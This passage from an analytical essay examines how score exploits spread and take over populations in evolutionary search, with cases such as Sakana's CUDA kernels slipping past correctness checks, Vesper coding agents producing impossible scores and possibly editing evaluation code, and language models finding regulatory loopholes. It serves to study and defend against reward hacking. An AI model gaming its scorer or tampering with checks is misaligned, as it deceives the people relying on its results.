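The number of honest candidates recovers quickly if any are left. Suppose the repaired score ranks every exploit below every honest candidate. With seven-way tournaments, a parent is an exploit only if all seven contestants are. The exploits' share falls from 91 to 51 per cent in one generation and to about 1 per cent in the next. But most of the new population would still come from one honest ancestor, so the repair would not restore the lost diversity.

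Repairing the score quickly still matters after the last honest candidate has gone. An exploit that appears late in a run probably descends from a fairly good honest candidate and may still contain some of its useful parts. Once those parts no longer affect the score, selection no longer protects them from mutation. If a useful part consists of ten instructions, and each has a 1 per cent chance of mutating, about 90 per cent of children inherit the part intact. After 50 generations, only about seven candidates in 1,000 would still have it, and after 100, probably none would.

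### Continuing, restoring or restarting

The easiest option after repairing the score is to continue from the current population, and this sometimes works. If the exploit only added a fixed bonus to an otherwise accurate score, the population kept improving at the task while the exploit spread, so removing the bonus undoes little of that progress. Continuing is much less likely to work when the exploit replaced the task entirely.

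Mitchell and Forrest's blocks show how poor a starting point a converged population can be. A particular block of eight 1s has a 1 in 256 chance of appearing in a random string, so a fresh random population of 1,000 has a 98 per cent chance of containing it. If every candidate is instead a copy of one exploit with four of those eight bits wrong, and each bit mutates with probability 1/64, the chance that the next 1,000 children include the complete block is about 0.006 per cent.

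Later generations can move further from the exploit, which improves the odds of recovery. But Goldberg and Deb note that the wait for mutation to restore a lost combination grows exponentially with the number of positions that must all be correct at once. They consider rediscovery by mutation reasonable for small combinations but impractical for large ones.

Restarting from random candidates restores variety and removes the hitchhikers, but discards the legitimate progress. If the exploit appeared at generation 200 and the designer repaired the score at generation 212, a restart with 1,000 candidates throws away the results of about 212,000 evaluations. The designer must also decide how long to run the new search before giving up.

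Restoring the population saved at generation 199 would take only about 13,000 evaluations, plus 1,000 to score the saved candidates under the new rules. That makes it the best choice in most cases, as long as the saved population predates the sweep. Seven-way tournaments complete a takeover in 4.5 generations, so a search that overwrites its only backup every five generations may have nothing useful to restore. Keeping several older copies avoids this problem with few extra resources.

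One disadvantage of a saved population is that it contains the exploit's ancestors, or candidates much like them, so it is probably close to any related loophole the repair missed. A fresh population may take longer to reach that loophole, but the repaired score would reward exploiting it just as much.

### When a second exploit follows the repair

Peter Krcah's jumping creatures show how a repair can remove an exploit but leave its main advantage in place. According to Lehman and colleagues, he first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most runs produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres, but some produced tall towers that scored highly without moving. He then scored creatures by the greatest distance between the ground and the block that had started closest to it. A motionless tower now earned nothing, because its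 lowest block stayed on the ground.

Some creatures in the next experiments scored nearly ten times better. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Each one kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first and swung the foot up into the air. Krcah discovered this only when he watched them, since judging by the scores alone, they seemed to have become much better at jumping.

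Both exploits depended on height. A creature that turns upside down can raise its foot by roughly the length of its body, so the new score still favoured long bodies. These could have come from the towers if the second experiments started with creatures from the first, but selection could also have produced them from random creatures. Lehman and colleagues don't report which population the second experiments started from, or how common either exploit became, so we can't tell from this case whether the first takeover helped cause the second exploit.

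William Punch's search for carbon structures has the same gap. He and a group of physicists wanted to find a new low-energy structure similar to a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon atoms. The search scored structures using the physicists' model of the forces between atoms. It found very low energies by placing all the atoms at the same point. The physicists changed the model to prevent this, but the next search found more low-energy results that broke a different physical law. They then ended the collaboration.

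This sequence could have occurred without any loss of variety. The model may have contained both loopholes from the beginning, with the first giving lower energies than the second. Candidates that used the weaker loophole would then have lost to those that used the stronger one. Once the physicists removed the stronger loophole, candidates that used the weaker one could win, even in a fresh population.

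Other repairs in the same collection succeeded. Sims corrected errors in his physics simulator that had let creatures gain free energy by twitching or by knocking their own body parts together, and the creatures then evolved realistic ways of moving. The developers of NERO, a video game with evolving robots, fixed a bug that had let robots walk up walls, and the robots then learned to go around them. But because the stories in the collection were volunteered, they can't be used to estimate how often repairs succeed.

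Charles Ofria needed three attempts to stop the replication rates of digital organisms from improving. He first tested every mutant in an isolated environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The rates eventually rose anyway, because the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's fixed inputs. Ofria replaced these with inputs like those in the normal environment, and organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test. Finally, he dropped the separate test and compared each organism's replication rate with those of its ancestors while it was running in the normal environment.

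The most systematic evidence on repeated repairs comes from language models. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated environments based on rules such as those governing airline tickets and drug patents. A model reads the rules and writes a plan, and a second, fixed model turns the plan into actions and a score. Reinforcement learning then trains the first model to write higher-scoring plans. Whenever a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a new rule against it and adds the rule to the next prompt.

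Liu and colleagues continued this for 100 rounds in five environments and counted between 12 and 65 distinct loopholes in each. In most environments, new loopholes kept appearing long after the best scores had stopped rising. The larger counts probably overstate the number of different flaws in the rules, because many added rules banned a plan's wording but not its mechanism. Later plans often used the same mechanism in wording that complied with the new rule. Krcah's repair failed in a similar way, because it removed the reward for a motionless tower but kept the reward for height.

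Their other tests examine more directly whether an earlier exploit causes the next one. In 32 environments based on real regulations, they measured how many historically patched loopholes each method rediscovered. Reinforcement learning with repeated repairs found 61 per cent. Sampling the same number of plans from the untrained model in one pass, with no repairs, found 54 per cent. The one-pass method had no earlier exploit to build on, so the model could probably have found most of these loopholes from the start. A population search that used a language model for mutation and recombination found 53 per cent.

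Liu and colleagues also tried resetting the model's newly trained weights every three rounds, which is a little like restarting a search. The average share of loopholes it found across the three environments they tested barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.67. If each exploit depended heavily on what the model had learned from the last one, the resets should have made a larger difference. But a reset leaves the original model intact, including its existing knowledge of regulations, so it is much milder than replacing an evolved population with random candidates.

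An evolutionary version of this test would run the converged population, a saved population and a fresh one many times each under the same repaired score. With 50 runs per starting point, if a second exploit appeared in 60 per cent of runs from the converged population and 30 per cent of runs from the fresh one, that would be good evidence that the first takeover had contributed to it. A difference between 45 and 35 per cent could easily be chance.

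## Population structures and selection rules that slow a takeover

Slowing an exploit's spread gives the designer more time to notice it and leaves more honest candidates to save. The designer can do this before anyone knows what the exploit is, either by limiting which candidates compete with each other or by changing how a candidate's score affects the number of copies it gets. Honest improvements spread the same way, so nearly every such measure slows them too.

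### Rings and grids

The takeover times calculated so far are for a well-mixed population, in which any candidate can compete with any other. In a cellular algorithm, each candidate has a fixed place and competes only with its neighbours. The simplest layout is a ring, where the next occupant of each place comes from that place or one of the two beside it. An exploit can then spread by at most one place in each direction per generation. After t generations it has at most 2t + 1 copies, so it needs at least 500 generations to fill a ring of 1,000.

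On a square grid with opposite edges joined, each place has four neighbours, and the exploit spreads outwards in a diamond. Until the diamond meets itself, it contains at most 2t² + 2t + 1 copies after t generations. On a 32 by 32 grid, the farthest place is 16 rows and 16 columns from the start, so filling all 1,024 places takes at least 32 generations.

| Generation | Well mixed, binary tournaments | 32 by 32 grid, fastest possible | Ring of 1,000, fastest possible |
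|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6% | 4% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 23% | 14% | 1.7% |
| 12 | 98% | 31% | 2.5% |
| 16 | 100% | 53% | 3.3% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 6.5% |
| 500 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The exploit spreads faster on the grid at first because the grid column is calculated as if every neighbour of an exploit adopts it at once, whereas a binary tournament only doubles the number of copies. The grid soon falls behind because only the copies at the edge of the diamond can still spread, while the rest are surrounded by other copies. In a well-mixed population, every copy keeps meeting individuals without the exploit until few of them are left.

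Population size affects takeover time much more on a grid or ring than in a well-mixed population. Under binary tournaments, increasing a well-mixed population from 1,000 candidates to a million adds about 11 generations to the takeover. The same increase raises the minimum takeover time from 32 generations to 1,000 on a square grid, and from 500 to 500,000 on a ring.

Chance slows the spread further. Suppose each place on the ring holds a binary tournament between two random draws from itself and its two neighbours, and a place that has the exploit always keeps it. The exploit then spreads to an adjacent place with probability 5/9 per generation, and takeover of 1,000 places takes about 900 generations.

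The extra time gives the search more chances to find an honest candidate that outscores the exploit. Even if the exploit spreads as fast as possible, the search scores about 16,000 honest candidates before the exploit fills the grid and 250,000 before it fills the ring, compared with 8,600 in the well-mixed case. If one honest candidate in 10,000 outscores the exploit, the chance that at least one appears is 58 per cent in the well-mixed case and 81 per cent on the grid, and on the ring one is almost certain to appear. Lesser improvements also last longer. One that starts opposite the exploit on the ring can hold half the places at generation 250, when the two families meet, but in a well-mixed population it would be nearly gone by generation 12.

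But a real breakthrough also takes at least 500 generations to cross the ring. In a run of only 100 generations, it can reach at most a fifth of the population, and two useful parts that arise far apart may never combine in one candidate.

Simoncini, Collard and colleagues (2008) measured takeover times on a 20 by 20 wrapped grid in *On the influence of selection operators on performances in cellular Genetic Algorithms*. They gave one candidate a score of 1 and the other 399 a score of 0, applied only selection, and averaged 1,000 simulations for each setting. Takeover on this grid takes at least 20 generations, while a well-mixed population of 400 takes 11.2 under binary tournaments.

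The first of two methods used to slow the spread was a softened tournament, in which the worse of two contestants usually wins. Takeover lasted 70.4 generations when the worse contestant won 80 per cent of the time and 79.6 generations when it won 85 per cent. The exploit still spreads on the grid because a tournament winner can't replace an occupant with a higher score. In a generational search without a grid, the same rule would eliminate the exploit.

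The second was anisotropic selection, which makes neighbours in some directions more likely to enter a tournament. At a setting of 0.92, each draw has a 38 per cent chance of picking the neighbour above, the same chance of picking the one below, and a 1.6 per cent chance of picking each side neighbour. An exploit therefore spreads quickly along its own column but rarely crosses into the next. Takeover took 65.7 generations at this setting and 75.3 at 0.94. At 1, columns never interact, so the exploit can't leave the column it started in.

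Simoncini and colleagues chose these settings because they gave the best results on three versions of a hard planning problem, which assigns facilities to locations so that heavy traffic travels short distances. Over 200 runs per setting, weakening selection improved the average result up to a threshold and made it worse beyond that. Slowing takeover to about 70 generations can therefore improve results on this problem, at least compared with the standard grid. But the two methods peaked at different takeover times, and the slower one gave better results on only two of the three versions. Simoncini and colleagues conclude that selection pressure alone doesn't explain performance.

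Those runs lasted 2,000 or 3,000 generations, and even at the best settings, an exploit that outscored everything else could fill the grid in about 4 per cent of that time or less. The grid delays takeover, but once takeover has happened, the remaining generations are no safer than in an ordinary population.

### Islands

An island model divides the population into groups that each behave like a small well-mixed population. The groups evolve independently for a fixed number of generations, called the migration interval, and then exchange candidates along a network such as a ring (Mambrini and Sudholt, 2014).

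Suppose ten islands of 100 candidates form a ring, and every 50 generations each island sends a copy of its best candidate to both neighbours. With binary tournaments, an exploit fills its own island in about nine generations, but it can spread to other islands only at a migration. It reaches the farthest island at the fifth migration, 200 to 250 generations after it appeared. If each island sent its best candidate to all the others, the exploit would reach every island at the first migration. In this example, takeover time depends far more on the migration interval and the network than on the tournament size.

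Without migration, an exploit cannot spread between islands, but it can still arise separately on more than one. If each of five islands has a 20 per cent chance of finding the exploit during a run, the chance that at least one stays free of it is above 99.9 per cent. With enough migration, a single discovery would reach all five islands, and at least one island finds the exploit in 67 per cent of runs. Complete isolation also confines a legitimate breakthrough to the island where it arose, so the designer is in effect running five smaller searches.

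### OpenEvolve's settings

Islands are a standard part of recent searches in which a language model writes the mutations. AlphaEvolve, a closed system from Google DeepMind, uses them to evolve computer programs, and OpenEvolve is an open-source version of it. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) used what they call OpenEvolve's official island settings for OpenEvolve and their own system, Vesper. Each search had five islands with at most five programs each. It drew 70 per cent of parents from the top fifth by score and 30 per cent from the rest, and programs migrated between islands after every 50 completed programs.

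On an island of five programs, the top fifth is one program, so a program that ranks first because of a new exploit produces about 70 per cent of the island's children. This is 3.5 children for every five births, compared with two under the strongest linear ranking. If every child inherits the exploit and the database drops the lowest scorer at each birth, the exploit fills the island after about five births. If births are spread evenly over the islands, the whole search produces about 25 programs in that time.

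The 70 per cent is also a lower limit on the share of children that could acquire the exploit. OpenEvolve's prompts showed the model the three highest-scoring programs and two more chosen for diversity. When the model is asked to improve a parent that lacks the exploit, it can copy the exploit from one of these examples, which random mutation can't do.

Whether migration runs one way or both ways around the ring changes the result by a factor of about two. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the best tenth of each island goes to "adjacent islands", and a second description of the same software, discussed below, uses "neighboring islands". Both phrases suggest that copies go in both directions. OpenEvolve's project page mentions only a ring with "controlled gene flow", which could mean either. A tenth of five programs is half a program, so migration happens only if the software rounds up to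 one.

With two-way migration, every island is at most two steps from the one where the exploit was discovered, and the exploit reaches all five within 100 programs of its discovery. With one-way migration, the last island is four steps away, and the exploit reaches it within 200 programs. Filling that last island takes about 25 more. Under the same parent-selection rule, an exploit would fill one undivided population of 25 in about 39 programs, so the islands delay the takeover by a factor of roughly two to three with two-way migration and four to six with one-way migration.

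The wait between migrations is short relative to a long run. OpenEvolve wrote about 1,500 programs or more in each of its runs on the main budget, enough for around 30 migrations. Vesper's runs with a cheaper model produced only about 90 to 110 programs, enough for one or two. An exploit found halfway through such a run might never leave its neighbourhood.

Vesper also has an optional feature that lets its coding agents search the records of past attempts on every island. Ishibashi and colleagues point out that a program found this way doesn't become a parent, but an agent can still copy what it reads. Ideas can therefore spread between islands even though the programs stay separate. With one model, reviewers flagged 16.6 per cent of programs as exploits with the feature on and 7.8 per cent with it off, though there were only two runs of each.

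### Program databases

*ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of how OpenEvolve decides which programs to keep, since the published description of AlphaEvolve's database is brief. A new program joins its parent's island, where a method called MAP-Elites sorts programs into a grid by features such as length and how much they differ from others. Each cell holds one program, and a new program replaces the occupant only if it scores higher.

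The grid stops an exploit from directly replacing honest programs in other cells. It does little to protect the honest program the exploit came from, because an exploit made by deleting a few characters is almost the same length and will often fall in the same cell. OpenEvolve also limits the total number of programs. Once the database is full, it removes the lowest scorers but always keeps the best program overall and the newest one. Exploits that vary in length can occupy many cells, and each new one pushes out a low-scoring honest program.

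An archive of the top programs from all the islands supplies many of the parents. If an island can draw on archive members from other islands, an exploit can reach it without migration. According to Wang and colleagues, AlphaEvolve stores the best solution found so far and reuses it in later steps. This could give an exploit another way to spread between islands, although OpenEvolve and ThetaEvolve don't have this feature.

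A larger database can also slow a takeover. Wang and colleagues give OpenEvolve's limit as 70 programs, compared with 25 in Vesper's settings. With 14 programs per island, the top fifth contains two or three, and a lone exploit would be the parent of about 23 to 35 per cent of the children if the top programs were equally likely to be chosen. ThetaEvolve stores 10,000 programs on ten islands and doesn't begin discarding low scorers until it has generated about 10,000. If an exploit were found early, programs without it would therefore stay in the database for some time, although they would be chosen as parents less often.

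In tests with a small language model, the 70-program database progressed faster than the larger one during roughly the first 20,000 programs, because it returned to its best programs more often. After that it improved little, while the larger database kept improving. Storing more programs therefore helps only in a long search.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the islands and grid with a single queue ordered by score. The task was to fit 26 circles into a unit square and maximize the sum of their radii. The average best sum over three runs fell from 2.35 to 2.05, and every run with the queue did worse than every run with the full design. The islands and grid can therefore help a legitimate search as well as slow down an exploit, at least with a small model on this task.

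Some island models wipe whole islands. *program database*, code hosted on Hugging Face that appears to follow DeepMind's earlier FunSearch system, sorts the islands by their best score, wipes the worst half, and restarts each wiped island with the best program from a randomly chosen survivor. This is like truncation to the top half, applied to islands instead of candidates. Suppose one of ten islands has an exploit. Islands whose programs only do the task are wiped first, so the island with the exploit survives. Each of the five restarted islands has a one in five chance of receiving the exploit, so on average two islands have it after the first reset. The number then doubles to four and eight, and the fourth reset fills all ten.

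Using more islands didn't stop an exploit from outranking the legitimate programs in a recent search for ways to reduce a language model's memory use. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, used OpenEvolve to write rules for choosing which parts of a stored prompt to discard. The exploit discarded nothing and scored as well as the uncompressed model. It became the best program in one run with nine islands and 400 programs, and in another with 12 islands and 600 programs. In the second run, migration took place every five generations, so a two-way ring could have carried the exploit to every island in about 30 generations.

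In a third run, also with 12 islands, the best program at iteration 1,073 was honest and nearly matched the best rule the researchers found elsewhere. By iteration 1,264, the same kind of exploit had replaced it at the top, and Poudel and colleagues say the search didn't retain the honest program. Twelve islands and a grid weren't enough to preserve it. Their account follows the best program, not the number of exploits on each island, so it doesn't show that the exploit filled the database.

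A run may use fewer islands than its settings file specifies. An OpenEvolve user reported a bug that put every program on the first island. In a run set up with three islands, the first held 11 programs and the other two were empty. The software chose a target island for each child but apparently didn't use it when storing the program. Designers who rely on islands can catch this problem by checking how many programs each one contains.

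### Weaker, scheduled and adaptive pressure

The simplest alternative is to leave the population well mixed and weaken selection everywhere. In binary tournaments that the better contestant wins with probability p, multiplying the approximate takeover time by the selection intensity gives

2 ln(n − 1) / √π

which doesn't depend on p. For 1,000 candidates it is about 7.8. If the standard deviation of honest scores stayed constant, selection would therefore have time to raise their mean by the same 7.8 standard deviations before takeover, however weak the pressure. At p = 0.55, takeover lasts about 138 generations instead of 13.8 by the same approximation, but honest progress is also ten times slower.

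Weaker pressure still has some advantages. The search scores ten times as many candidates during the longer takeover, so a rare honest mutation is more likely to appear. A new exploit also dies out by chance more often, about 82 per cent of the time at p = 0.55 compared with 20 per cent at p = 1, though a new honest leader is just as likely to die out.

Some designers schedule weak selection at the start to keep variety and strong selection later to refine the best solutions. In the tournament equation, each round then raises the honest share to the power of that round's tournament size, so takeover is complete when the product of all the tournament sizes since the discovery reaches about n ln n, which is about 6,900 for 1,000 candidates.

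Suppose the search uses binary tournaments for 100 generations and seven-way tournaments after that. An exploit found at generation 20 takes over in 12.8 generations, long before the switch. One found at generation 95 grows to 32 copies in five binary rounds, then takes over in fewer than three seven-way rounds, for a total of 7.8 generations. One found after the switch takes over in 4.5 generations. The schedule slows early exploits but offers no extra protection late in the run, when the legitimate candidates have taken more work to produce.

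Schedules hold back fragile exploits for longer. For example, an exploit with an inheritance rate of 0.3 can persist only once the seven-way tournaments begin. If mutation keeps finding it, it will become established soon after the switch. The drawback is that the search progresses slowly for its first 100 generations. On onemax, it starts out less than half as fast as it would with seven-way tournaments.

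An adaptive rule adjusts selection pressure according to measurements taken during the run, for example by reducing the tournament size when one family becomes too common. With seven-way tournaments, an exploit already makes up 29 per cent of the population at generation 3. If the rule switches to binary tournaments at that point, the exploit still takes over by generation 8. If it switches to choosing parents at random, the exploit stays at about 29 per cent on average, but selection for honest improvements also stops. The takeover resumes when the rule restores the pressure.

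When a rule adjusts selection pressure during a run, the signal it measures matters as much as its response. Rules that treat a rising best score as a sign of success will keep the pressure high just when an exploit appears. A rule could instead respond to a sudden jump in the best score by choosing parents at random. It would act while the exploit still had only one copy, giving the designer time to inspect it. But real breakthroughs also cause jumps, so the search would pause for each of them.

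### Lexicase selection

Lexicase selection can limit an exploit's share of the population, not just delay its growth. It applies to tasks with many tests, such as the program-writing problems Boldi and colleagues used, and doesn't add the results into one score. To choose a parent, it puts the tests in random order and keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first test. It then filters these by the second test, and so on until one candidate remains or the tests run out. If several candidates remain after the last test, it picks one at random.

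Suppose there are 100 tests, and an exploit gets a million points on one but loses to some honest candidate on each of the others. It would win every tournament based on total score. Under lexicase selection, it becomes a parent only if its test comes first, which happens 1 per cent of the time. With 1,000 parent slots, it gets ten copies on average in the first generation. This is faster initial growth than under seven-way tournament selection, but it then stops because the copies all depend on the same test and together still get only ten slots per generation on average.

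The limit depends on how many tests the exploit scores best on. If it scores best on 90 of the 100 tests, with no ties, it takes at least 90 per cent of the parent slots in a single generation. Researchers call this hyperselection. Candidates that do not use the exploit but score best on the other tests can survive in the remaining slots, but most of the search's effort then goes into copies of the exploit.

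An exploit is even worse if it passes every test and each of its rivals fails at least one. No test can eliminate it, and each rival drops out when a test it fails comes up, so the exploit wins all 1,000 slots. A program that reads the expected answers from a file could do this. Lexicase selection therefore limits the spread of a loophole that affects a few tests but speeds up the spread of one that affects them all. If the task has just one test, such as distance walked, the highest scorer always wins and takeover takes one generation.

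Designers sometimes save computing time by scoring each generation on a random sample of the tests. This practice is called down-sampling, and Boldi and colleagues also studied it. If the sample contains ten of the 100 tests, the test that a single-test exploit relies on is missing 90 per cent of the time. The exploit leaves no children in those generations, so without elitism it usually disappears quickly. A legitimate candidate that is best on just one difficult test tends to disappear for the same reason.

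Lexicase selection can be slow to run. Choosing 1,000 parents from 1,000 candidates using 100 tests may take 100 million comparisons per generation, although most candidates usually drop out early. It can also overlook useful generalists, because a candidate that comes second on every test, behind a different winner each time, never becomes a parent.

### Fitness uniform selection

Marcus Hutter and Shane Legg proposed fitness uniform selection, which spreads parents across the range of scores. It draws a random number between the lowest and highest scores in the population, with every value equally likely, and picks the candidate whose score is closest. If several candidates share that score, it picks one at random. Adding copies of a candidate therefore doesn't increase the chance that one of them is selected.

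This is enough to hold back an exploit with a small lead. Suppose 999 honest candidates score between 0 and 100 and an exploit scores 101. The exploit is closest only when the random number exceeds 100.5, so it gets about five parent slots in 1,000. As its copies increase, they share the same five slots, so the exploit never takes over if the range of scores doesn't change.

An extreme exploit produces a very different result. Suppose it scores a million, the best honest candidate scores 100 and the next best scores 99. The random number now falls between 0 and a million. The exploit is closest if the number is above 500,050, and the best honest candidate is closest if it is between 99.5 and 500,050, so each gets almost exactly half of the selections. The other 998 honest candidates share about one selection in 10,000, and there is roughly a 90 per cent chance that none of them becomes a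 parent in the next generation.

The exploit stays at about half the population because its copies still share one half of the range. The rule prevents a complete takeover, but it also replaces nearly all the variety among the honest candidates with children of one candidate. In every later generation, the best honest child again gets almost all of the honest half. This makes the honest search nearly the same as truncation to a single parent, so it is likely to converge prematurely.

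Even this protection works only if no candidate scores between the two groups. Suppose mutation damages one copy of the exploit so that it scores 1,000 instead of a million. The best honest candidate is then the closest one only for target scores between 99.5 and 550. Out of 1,000 parent slots, the honest candidates together get about half a slot on average, and there is a 58 per cent chance that they get none. A loophole that candidates can use to different degrees can therefore take over almost at once under this rule.

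A cap on scores removes most of the problem if the designer knows roughly what an honest candidate could achieve. With a cap of 150, the exploit and the best honest candidate each get about 17 per cent of selections, and the rest share 66 per cent. A damaged copy that scores 1,000 before the cap also counts as 150, so it no longer crowds out the honest candidates.

Fitness uniform selection is also slow when the score is accurate. If most of the population scores around 80 but a few candidates score near zero, parents chosen evenly across the range from 0 to 100 average about 50. This is below the population mean, so the selection intensity is negative. A real improvement from 100 to 101 gets the same five slots as the exploit did, and nearly all the remaining evaluations go to the children of candidates the search has already surpassed.

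## What recorded runs show about the spread of exploits

Most published accounts of exploits describe only the highest-scoring candidate. They don't count the exploits in each generation or trace their parents, so they can't show that an exploit spread by inheritance. In some accounts, exploits became common in ways the takeover formulas don't cover.

### Aircraft brakes, climbing robots and deleted files

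In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved control software for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. The software adjusted the pressure on two drums attached to the cable, and it scored well if it stopped the aircraft with little stress on the pilot or the equipment. According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the search to need many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. These solutions produced a force so large that the number overflowed to zero, so the simulator calculated that the aircraft had stopped without any stress.

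We can't tell from "almost immediately" whether the exploit took over the population. Suppose 5 per cent of random controllers caused the overflow. A population of 1,000 would then start with about 50 copies of the exploit, and the best score would be nearly perfect before selection had copied anything. Binary tournaments would spread it to the whole population in about seven generations, compared with 13 if it started as a single copy. The account doesn't include the number of copies, so it shows only that the exploit was easy to find.

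In the video game NERO, robots evolved a wiggle that let them climb walls. The wiggle evolved "consistently" during the game's development, which is better evidence that a search can find the same exploit repeatedly than of how an exploit spreads through a population. Lehman and colleagues trace the wiggle to a little-known bug in the game engine, but they don't say how many robots had it or how quickly it spread.

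GenProg evolves repairs for faulty computer programs and scores each repaired program by the number of tests it passes. In one evaluation, the tests for a sorting program checked only whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which the tests accepted. This exploit is heritable and probably robust, because once a program skips its sorting code, mutations in that code no longer affect the result.

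In another GenProg experiment, the score measured how closely a program's output matched a target stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were still broken. One program had deleted the target files when it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever a target was missing, so other programs got perfect scores too.

The other programs hadn't inherited anything from the one that deleted the files, although this looks like an extremely fast sweep on a graph of scores. Under tournament selection, the speed alone would suggest that the high scores weren't spreading by inheritance. Binary tournaments can only about double a rare exploit's copies in each generation, so they can't turn one perfect score into hundreds in one generation.

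Once every program has the same perfect score, selection cannot favor any of them, and the program that deleted the files might disappear in the next generation. The search is still ruined, because the files stay deleted and selection no longer weeds out mutations that break useful repairs. A single exploit can therefore determine every later score without spreading through the population. Restoring the files and scoring each program separately would show how many programs contained the code that deletes them.

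### Stories chosen from 90 submissions

Experimenters mostly report exploits that were hard to miss, which can make takeovers look almost universal even when they are uncommon. Suppose only one exploit in five takes over its population. If experimenters notice 90 per cent of those and 1 per cent of the others, takeovers make up 96 per cent of the exploits they notice. Lehman and colleagues probably increased this bias by choosing 32 anecdotes from the 90 submissions they received for a "greatest hits" collection, because an exploit that briefly appeared and vanished makes a poor story.

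The collection also can't be used to estimate how often exploits arise or take over, because it doesn't record how many searches its contributors ran without finding one, or how many exploits lost to a legitimate solution. Lehman and colleagues wanted to preserve stories that researchers had mostly passed on by word of mouth, not to estimate these numbers. They say that experimenters often treat such surprises as obstacles, fix the bug and move on. That habit also explains the missing data, because few people keep counting exploits in a run they have decided to discard.

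### Sakana's CUDA kernels

Recent searches that use a language model to write the candidates leave much better records, because the software usually stores every program. In February 2025, the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The score rewarded speed, provided the kernel's output matched a reference program's. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times on some tasks.

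Outside programmers soon found that one kernel with a reported speedup of about 150 times was slower than the original. Sakana then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. A kernel could pass by returning memory that still held the reference program's answer instead of doing the calculation.

Sakana had also published an archive of more than 30,000 kernels, so other researchers could measure how common the exploit became. They could rerun each kernel with clean memory and count how many no longer gave the right answer. Counting by task would show whether the exploit appeared in a few searches or in most. Similar code in many failed kernels would suggest they shared a common ancestor.

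Even a complete count of the archive would give only the exploit's overall share. To reconstruct a takeover, researchers would also need each kernel's parent and the order in which the search produced the kernels. Without the parents, they couldn't easily tell whether 500 kernels inherited the exploit from one ancestor or the language model produced it separately each time. A language model might produce the same complicated exploit hundreds of times, which random mutation is unlikely to do.

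### Exploits in circle packing

Ishibashi and colleagues counted exploits program by program in Vesper, their evolutionary search with coding agents. The task was again circle packing, scored by the sum of the radii of 26 circles in a unit square. After Vesper scored a program, a second agent, running the smaller model GPT-5.1-codex-mini, read the code and judged whether it solved the problem or exploited the scoring. Programs that this agent flagged as exploits could not become parents.

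For each condition, the table shows the average number of programs and flagged programs over two runs, and the highest scores. Nobody counted exploits in the runs without the review.

| Model | Access to past attempts | Review | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest raw score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | – | Above 10^10 | 2.63599 |
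| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | Above 10^10 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |

A raw score above 10^10 is certainly an exploit. The circles can't overlap, so their total area is at most 1 and the sum of their squared radii is at most 1/π. For a fixed total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 are equal, which gives an upper limit of √(26/π), or about 2.88. For the runs without review, Ishibashi and colleagues excluded scores above 3 before reporting the best valid score. That rule can't remove a valid packing, but it would miss a program that gained a little by letting its circles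 overlap. Three of the GPT-5.2-codex conditions reached the same score to five decimal places, so they probably found the same packing rather than three different flaws.

The 7.8 and 16.6 per cent figures measure how often the agent discovered exploits, not how far exploits spread. Flagged programs left no children, so the agent wrote each exploit afresh unless the reviewer had missed it in a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues give a slightly different count for the first row, 29 of 352 programs, or 8.2 per cent. They don't report how accurate the reviewer was, so some flagged programs may not have contained exploits.

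Discovery at this rate can fill a population with exploits even without selection. Suppose 7.8 per cent of the children of honest programs are exploits, exploits produce only exploits, and the search picks parents at random. The honest share is then multiplied by 0.922 each generation, falling below half after nine generations and below 2 per cent after 49. A high share of exploits in a search like Vesper is therefore weak evidence of a takeover by inheritance unless someone has also traced the exploits' descent.

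The flagged share was higher when agents could access past attempts. The agents probably weren't copying earlier exploits, though, because Ishibashi and colleagues say those records held only programs that had passed review.

Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, and the evidence for this within Vesper is fairly good. The smaller model had no flagged programs out of about 375. It was in effect reviewing its own work, but its unreviewed runs didn't produce any impossible scores either. Capability alone doesn't explain the exploits, however. Ishibashi and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2-codex in OpenEvolve, where it wrote about 1,510 programs per run with no review, and the highest raw score was only 2.54. In OpenEvolve, the model returns its code in a single reply and can't run programs or read the scoring code as Vesper's agents can. The exploits that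 scored above 10^10 may therefore have needed both a capable model and this access.

Vesper's design could also make tampering with the scorer heritable. Its starting branch contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code, and each new agent works on a copy of its parent's branch. If the system scored each program with the evaluation code on that program's branch, an agent's change to the code would pass to the program's descendants but would not affect other programs. By contrast, the GenProg program that deleted the target files immediately changed its peers' scores, whether or not they were related to it.

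### Whether Vesper's exploits ruined the later search

Ishibashi and colleagues warn that if one exploit dominates parent selection, bad strategies can spread through the population and make the rest of the search meaningless. Their results don't support their claim that GPT-5.2-codex did better when the system's review removed exploits. The best valid score was the same with and without review when the model couldn't access past attempts, and 0.005 higher without review when it could.

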